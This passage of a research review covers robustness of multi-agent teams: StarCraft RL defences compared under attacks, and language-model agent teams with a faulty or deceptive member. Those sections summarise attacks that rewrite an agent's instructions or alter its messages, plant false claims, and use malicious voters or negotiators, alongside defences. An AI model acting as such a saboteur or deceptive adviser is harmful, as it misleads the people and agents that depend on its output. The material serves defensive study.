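With QMIX, ERNIE did better than no defence under every attack, but it did not beat training with random disturbances, a much simpler method. The two were about level under EGA, and random disturbances led by 13 points under Wolfpack. Based on the spread between runs, that gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With VDN, ERNIE teams won 43.2 per cent of battles under Wolfpack, slightly less than undefended teams, while teams trained with random disturbances won 61.5 per cent. With QPLEX,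 the two methods tied at about 53 per cent.

These results concern ERNIE's penalty on observations, not ERNIE-A. Every attack in the table alters actions, which puts an observation penalty at a disadvantage.

WALL's score under Wolfpack is unsurprising, since its teams trained against that attack. Its lead under EGA is better evidence, because ROMANCE trained against EGA and WALL still won 6 points more. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues designed both WALL and the strongest attack. They also searched for good WALL settings on each map, while the rival methods kept their published settings. WALL teams also trained under heavier attack than they faced in the test. On the ten-unit MMM map, they trained with up to 52 altered actions per battle, twice the maximum in the test.

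### A retest with a missing unit

In 2026, Lee, Kang and colleagues at the same laboratory repeated much of this comparison, training the teams for ten million steps and adding IBAL, their interaction-breaking defence. They also included two tests that the older defences were not prepared for. In one, their own attack hides two parts of the team from each other and overrides some of the agents' actions. In the other, one randomly chosen unit is out of action for the whole battle. The table shows win rates averaged over the same six maps.

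| Training | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking attack | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 40.3 | 5.9 | 25.1 |
| Random actions | 59.6 | 4.5 | 33.1 |
| ERNIE | 54.7 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| ROMANCE | 63.8 | 13.5 | 40.2 |
| WALL | 92.0 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| IBAL | 85.8 | 86.2 | 79.8 |

ERNIE again did worse under Wolfpack than training with random actions. ROMANCE did better than training with random actions, but in the earlier comparison it did worse than training with random disturbances, so the ranking of the methods in the middle of the table is uncertain.

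WALL lost most of its advantage in the two new tests. It did slightly worse than ROMANCE when a unit was missing, which is one of the most ordinary failures a team can suffer. WALL teams had trained with disturbances that lasted four steps, and this evidently did little to prepare them for losing a unit permanently.

IBAL's lead calls for the same caution as WALL's. With the settings Lee, Kang and colleagues chose, the interaction-breaking attack overrides one unit's actions at every step on the three smallest maps, whereas Wolfpack strikes in only four to eight steps per battle. IBAL teams on those maps had therefore practised with something very close to a missing unit. This suggests that developers should train teams on failures that last as long as the ones they expect.

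The missing-unit test comes closer to measuring dependence than the attacks do. On the 2s3z map, ordinary QMIX teams won 97.6 per cent of battles with all five units and none with one missing. IBAL teams won 99.5 per cent with all five and 81.7 per cent with one missing. The battle can clearly be won without every unit, so the ordinary teams depended on their members far more than the task required. They seem to have depended on all five, since they lost whichever unit was missing. On 3m, where a team has three marines, IBAL won 25 per cent of battles with one missing. Much of the dependence there may come from the task, unless a better defence could win many more of these battles.

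Both comparisons come from one laboratory and mostly use the same code, so they are not independent replications of each other. No outside group seems to have repeated them.

### From mild to severe disturbance

Li, Mao and colleagues instead studied how ordinary training choices affect robustness, mostly without special defences. They trained 3,060 teams on 18 tasks and tested each team in 27 ways, which gives their total of 82,620 experiments. Each team had one undisturbed test, 13 tests for robustness and 13 for resilience. Six of the 13 disturbances corrupt observations, six change actions and one alters the environment.

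The study found that the link between normal performance and robustness weakens as disturbances grow. For each kind of disturbance, it compared the correlation between normal and disturbed reward with the average loss that the disturbance caused. These two quantities had a nearly linear relationship, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

A pattern like this would appear even if good cooperation gave no protection at all. Disturbed reward is normal reward minus a loss. If the size of the loss has nothing to do with normal reward, the correlation between normal and disturbed reward is

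$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

where $q$ is the spread of the losses across teams divided by the spread of their normal rewards. For a mild disturbance with $q = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.995. For a severe one with $q = 2$, it is 0.45. The practical advice still holds, because a team that earns more normally will usually also earn more under a mild disturbance. But the result doesn't show that learning to cooperate better makes a team lose less.

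The pattern was also weak for altered actions, the disturbance closest to a malicious or faulty teammate. The correlation for robustness was only 0.37 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.69 after Li, Mao and colleagues removed MADDPG, one of their three algorithms, which had performed unusually well when a single agent misbehaved. Removing a third of the algorithms after seeing the results makes the higher figure much less convincing.

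MADDPG was the most robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and a related algorithm, HAPPO, did better with corrupted observations. Li, Mao and colleagues point out that MADDPG adds random noise to its agents' actions throughout training. Its agents therefore practise with slightly unreliable teammates, much like the teams that trained with random disturbances in StarCraft. They also say a centralised critic makes MAPPO and HAPPO robust to corrupted observations, but this explanation is less convincing because MADDPG has centralised critics too.

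### Uncorrelated, or only less correlated?

Li, Mao and colleagues also conclude that robustness to one kind of disturbance is uncorrelated with robustness to another, whether the kinds differ in what is disturbed (observations, actions or the environment) or in how many agents are disturbed (one or all). If that were literally true, knowing that a team withstands false observations would not help predict how it handles a teammate's wrong actions.

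Their statistics support a weaker claim. They calculated the correlation between each pair of disturbances, then used analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different averages. If the average correlation were 0.7 between disturbances of the same kind and 0.4 between disturbances of different kinds, the test could easily find a significant difference, although neither average is zero.

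Other results in the study also count against zero correlation. Robustness to changes in the environment had a correlation above 0.88 with normal reward, and robustness to false observations was closely linked to it too. Two quantities that both follow a third closely can't be unrelated. If robustness to false observations had a correlation of 0.8 with normal reward, for example, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness would have to be at least 0.42.

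Even the evidence for a difference may be weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have counted every pair of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the published degrees of freedom imply 156 values. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds of disturbance would still be significant, with p-values of about 0.01 for robustness and 0.001 for resilience, but the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them would no longer be significant, with p-values of about 0.15 for robustness and 0.07 for resilience.

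That second comparison also appears to use 144 values, the size of a full 12-by-12 table. If the table includes each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself, the difference is exaggerated further. The test assumes the values are independent, but they aren't, because each disturbance appears in many pairs.

So robustness to false observations is probably a weak guide to robustness to wrong actions, and the case for separating one-agent from all-agent disturbances is weaker. Testing both is still sensible, because when the average correlation is low, a team could easily pass one test and fail the other. The missing-unit results for WALL are a clear example of a defence that didn't carry over.

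### Parameter sharing

On average, letting all agents share one network reduced normal reward, robustness and resilience. Robustness here means reward under disturbance, so it may have fallen partly because the teams had learned the task less well. Li, Mao and colleagues didn't separately test whether sharing a network also makes a team easier to disrupt.

In further tests on standard benchmarks without disturbances, the effect of separate networks depended on the task. They lowered the reward from 18.62 to 11.58 on the 3m map, where three identical marines can use much the same skills. They raised the reward from 19,273 to 28,280 in a simulated running task, where agents control different joints, such as a hip or an ankle, that need different skills.

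Li, Mao and colleagues found parameter sharing helpful when they looked for settings that work well in combination, and they recommend it for homogeneous agents. The evidence is weak because it comes mainly from three traffic tasks, and the analysis uses the best settings for each task, chosen after the results were known. The paper also calls the traffic agents homogeneous in one place and heterogeneous in another. The recommendation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that parameter sharing makes a homogeneous team less dependent on particular members.

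### Other training settings

Changing one training setting mattered more than changing the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. One setting that helped throughout was a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policies, so that the critic keeps up with changes in the policies it evaluates. Most published code uses the same rate for both.

Another method was to keep the best version of a team instead of the last one. Robustness can keep changing after normal reward has levelled off, so Li, Mao and colleagues tested each team at intervals and saved the version with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. This raised robustness by 13.62 per cent on average and the other two scores by less than 3 per cent. Some of the gain is automatic, because they used the same measures to select the version and to evaluate it. A developer who selected versions this way would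 need a separate set of disturbances for the final test.

Their other recommendations are less dependable. They advise using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that lets a little signal through where the common ReLU blocks it. They also advise switching off generalised advantage estimation, a standard way to smooth the learning signal over several steps. Each change helped on its own, but both had negative weights in the analysis of combined settings. In the running task, switching off the smoothing cut the reward from 19,273 to 6,629.

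### ERNIE with better settings

With the best settings for each task, ordinary teams improved by 52.60 per cent in cooperation, 34.78 per cent in robustness and 60.34 per cent in resilience. Li, Mao and colleagues then trained ERNIE teams with the same settings, without searching for new ones. These teams improved by 89.43, 65.83 and 82.96 per cent on the same measures over ERNIE with default settings.

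ERNIE's larger percentage gains don't mean that it overtook ordinary training. Suppose that under disturbance and with default settings, an ordinary team scores 10 points more than an untrained one, and an ERNIE team scores 8 points more. After the average gains in robustness, the ordinary team would be 13.5 points ahead of the untrained team, and the ERNIE team 13.3. The study reports how much ERNIE gained from better settings, but doesn't compare it with an undefended team using the same settings.

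The size of these gains matters for the StarCraft comparison because ERNIE and the other competing defences used their authors' settings, while WALL's settings came from a separate search. Tuning alone could change some of the smaller gaps in that table, but it is less likely to explain WALL's lead of 30 points or more under Wolfpack.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

The attackers in the Wolfpack comparison came from separate training runs, so a team could not succeed merely by memorising the attackers it trained against. But a determined opponent would train against the finished team. Li, Mao and colleagues included such attackers, as did the tests of MIR3 and the belief-based method, but no comparison has tested all the main defences against them.

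The few tests with adaptive attacks suggest that adaptation would matter. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) tested an adaptive attack on teams trained with ROMANCE, in battles with up to 27 friendly units. The attack did more damage to these teams than rival attacks did in every case. Against the other teams tested, a rival attack was slightly stronger on the two largest maps.

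*Learning to Contest* (2026) studies free-riders, which exploit cooperative teammates for their own gain without setting out to sabotage them. The study trains a six-agent team, then trains new free-riders to exploit it and scores their success. A score near 1 means they gained almost no advantage. Free-riders scored 1.8 to 2.2 against teams that had practised against a fixed opponent, and about 1.2 to 1.5 against teams that had practised against opponents that kept learning. It made little difference whether those opponents numbered one, four or a growing collection of past ones. A lone free-rider did better than a group, because a group left fewer cooperators to exploit. Saboteurs may well behave differently, since they gain from damage itself.

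Reporting only an average over attacks can also hide a weak point. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested four agents that had to reach their goals on a small grid, under 21 settings of an attack on their observations. The table shows success without attack and in the worst setting.

| Training | No attack | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% |
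| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial plus smoothing | 95.0% | 77.5% |

Smoothing added only 2.4 percentage points to adversarial training on average over all 21 settings, but it added 18 points in the worst setting. Each setting had 30 episodes, so the exact size of that 18-point gain is uncertain. The result still suggests that smoothing can improve on adversarial training alone, at least against false observations. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with ERNIE-A and a hostile teammate.

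### Team size, real machines and dependence

The StarCraft teams in the two main comparisons had three to ten units. The largest teams in the study by Li, Mao and colleagues had 38 agents, which controlled voltage in a simulated power network. Tests at these sizes are weak evidence about teams of hundreds, where one agent may matter far less and a hostile group may be much harder to find.

All these comparisons used simulators. Li, Mao and colleagues based theirs on real robots and on real traffic and power data, which makes the tasks more realistic, but they report no trials on physical machines. Such trials are rare, though MIR3 was tested on ten wheeled robots.

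None of the comparisons directly measured whether a defence reduced the team's dependence on a few agents. Even the result of the missing-unit test is an average over randomly chosen units. On the MMM map, for example, a ten-unit team that won every battle unless its only medical unit was missing would score 90 per cent. Disabling each unit in turn and reporting the lowest win rate would reveal that dependence. The experimenters already had everything they needed for this, and it would take only ten times as many test battles on their largest map.

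## Teams of language-model agents with a faulty member

Language-model agents work together by sending one another text. Each agent is a language model with written instructions for its role. On a programming job, for example, a planner might divide up the work, a coder might write the program, and a tester might check it. Developers usually build these teams from ready-made models without training them together, so there is no shared value function and no critic to smooth. How much a team relies on one member depends on which agents read its messages, which agent gives the final answer, and whether all the agents run on the same model.

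A faulty agent can do harm simply because other agents accept its messages. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested agents with and without a message from another agent, allowing the same number of attempts each time. On a database-query benchmark, GPT-4o mini abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 17 times with the message and twice without it.

### One faulty agent in six teams

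*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of team structure. It covers six published systems with two to five agents each. In the *linear* systems, messages pass one way along a chain. In the *flat* ones, agents talk back and forth as equals. In the *hierarchical* ones, a higher-level agent, such as a judge, receives the work of several others. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements of which of two texts is better. Two of the systems handled only programming.

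Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in one of two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite the agent's instructions so it does its usual job but adds errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages on their way to the others. By default, it corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message. The healthy agents are not told that anything is wrong. The table gives average scores out of 100.

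| Structure | Model | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Linear | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Flat | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

On average, linear teams lost 23.7 points, flat teams 10.5 and hierarchical teams 5.5. The loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, and smallest in translation, at 4.7. With rewritten instructions, linear teams scored lower on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5, apparently because GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions more faithfully.

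The ranking is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks. In the linear teams, only the faulty agent wrote the solution, while MAD, a hierarchical system in which two agents debate before a judge, had a second debater working on the same question as a backup. AgentVerse, the other hierarchical system, did much worse than MAD on programming. With GPT-3.5 and altered messages, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, as much as the linear system MetaGPT, while MAD lost 8.5.

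A cleaner comparison used four agents on the arithmetic questions. With one leader and three workers, the score fell from 36 percent to 30 or 28 percent, depending on the kind of fault. When all four agents talked to one another, it fell from 28 percent to 20 or 16 percent. But there were only 50 questions, so the group with a leader lost three or four correct answers and the other group lost four or six.

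In the main experiments, the faulty agent also never gave the final answer. Faults higher in the team's hierarchy did more harm when Huang and colleagues tested them. MetaGPT's programming score was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, which tells the coder what to build. When a leader compares several workers' answers, the team depends less on each worker and more on the leader.

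### Letting agents object

Huang and colleagues also tested two protections. The "Challenger" adds a line of duty to every agent's instructions, telling it to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before delivery. These are the programming scores of Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester:

| Fault | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
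|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The Challenger and the Inspector together recovered 96 per cent of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93 per cent of the loss from altered messages. The Challenger alone recovered 83 and 88 per cent respectively. The healthy agents could evidently spot most of the errors but had no instruction to look for them. Adding an Inspector makes the team depend on an agent that can rewrite every message, and the experiments didn't include a faulty Inspector. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are far behind current models, so the losses and recoveries may differ in size with newer ones.

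### How a false claim spreads

A leader can also spread an error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in a team and counted the agents that came to rely on it. The claim reached 82 to 100 per cent of agents, depending on the team's structure, and all of them in the star-shaped team, where every message passes through a central agent. In their model fitted to these runs, an agent had a 37 to 92 per cent chance per round of picking up the claim from another agent that held it, and at most a 2.5 per cent chance of dropping it. This is consistent with the result for Huang and colleagues' team with a leader, because a central agent can filter out an error by comparing independent answers but passes the error to every other agent if it accepts it.

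Filtering messages also requires something to check them against. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a team of seven in which six agents advise a seventh, which answers questions about a passage it can't read. In the worst case they found, each adviser had only part of the passage, and one deceptive adviser cut accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent. The seventh agent scored 37.9 per cent with no advice.

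An error does more damage when it reaches several agents at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared question. They tested six team structures and three Qwen models on questions that require combining information from several documents. Averaged over the structures, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the question did.

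### Five votes

Majority voting shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three agents are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote, and each errs 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the team errs about 6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the team errs 20 per cent of the time, like a single agent.

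Real teams fall in between. Suppose one question in ten fools all five agents, and on the rest each errs independently one time in nine. Each agent is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong only 11 per cent of the time. Adding voters can't bring the majority's error rate below 10 per cent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar lower limit for large committees from a model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models.

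One malicious voter among the five does nearly as much damage as all five making the same errors. If that voter always chooses the wrong answer and the other four err independently, the team gets the answer wrong whenever at least two of the four err, which happens 18 per cent of the time.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company did so more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3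 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies didn't help in competition mathematics.

### Agreeing on a number

Some teams have to negotiate until everyone agrees, which language models often fail to do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number won. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. Telling the larger of the two models that some agents might be malicious lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. Adding even one malicious agent to a group of eight made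 the success rate collapse. The malicious agents mostly stalled the talks and rarely got the group to accept a bad number.

In the classical theory of Byzantine agreement, honest agents can reach agreement as long as they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so fifteen honest agents should withstand seven bad ones. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model and found that they often failed to agree with only two bad ones present. In one set of ten trials, the honest agents agreed once. Agreement rose to about 100 per cent when a simple program discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, much like a trimmed mean. The theory guarantees that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, but a language model told to cooperate doesn't necessarily follow one.

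The test favored the filter because the bad agents pushed towards the extremes, where trimming works best. A subtler attacker could stay within the honest range. Trimming also doesn't work on essays or computer programs, because they have no highest or lowest value to discard. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by having agents score every answer, then combining the scores with a geometric median, which tolerates bad scorers as long as most are honest.

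### Replacing one message

Researchers have tested counterparts to single-agent influence and joint-action smoothness in teams of language-model agents. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) forced one agent to give a chosen output, let the others respond as usual, and recorded whether the team's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six GPT-3.5 agents on 500 exam questions that the team normally got right and 500 that it normally got wrong. Planted errors had the most effect when every agent was linked to every other, and up to 19 per cent less effect when the agents formed a chain. But planted correct answers also spread least in a chain. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

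The score for a whole team divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. If replacing any agent flipped the answer equally often in both teams, a chain of six would still score 1.8 times as high as a fully linked team, so the chain's real advantage is probably larger than 19 per cent. The score is also an average, so it can hide one indispensable agent.

Yu and colleagues measure how much an answer changes, which is closer to smoothness. They run a team twice, with and without a planted error, and have another language model rate how much each agent's input and output changed. From these ratings they estimate how strongly each agent passes changes on. The effects multiply along a chain of messages and add up over parallel routes. If three agents in a row each pass on half of a change, an eighth of it reaches the end, while if each passes on 90 per cent, 73 per cent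 does. Predictions made this way had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final answer.

Agents are influenced by their colleagues' reasoning as well as their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) edited colleagues' messages and found that the reasoning alone influenced the agent reading them about twice as much as the final answer alone.

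All these tests try particular replacements, whereas smoothness concerns the most damaging one. Nobody seems to have trained a team of language models with a penalty on such movements, as ERNIE-A does with its critic.

### Removing agents and links

Developers can reduce dependence more directly by cutting links or dropping agents, which also saves computation. AgentPrune learns which links to cut, and AgentDropout also removes agents. Shen and colleagues found that the resulting teams were no better than random networks with a moderate number of links at limiting the spread of errors while letting correct answers spread. Their method, which chooses links for each question, lost 1.2 points of accuracy when an attacker altered one agent's instructions. Chains and trees lost up to 11.8 points, although chains had resisted planted errors best in the earlier test. The two tests used different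 models, and information in a chain cannot bypass a bad agent near its end.

*SafeSieve* (2025) prunes agents whose contributions keep scoring badly. Adding low-quality agents to a team lowered accuracy on exam questions by 2.9 points with SafeSieve and by 7.3 points with AgentPrune.

Pruning can also remove backup agents. A second coder that repeats the first one's work looks useless until the first one fails. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) therefore puts agents on standby instead of deleting them, and can call them back when circumstances change. In its tests, with one compromised agent per round, every method that permanently deleted agents or links lost performance. Standby keeps the second coder available, but the team still needs a way to notice that the first one has failed.
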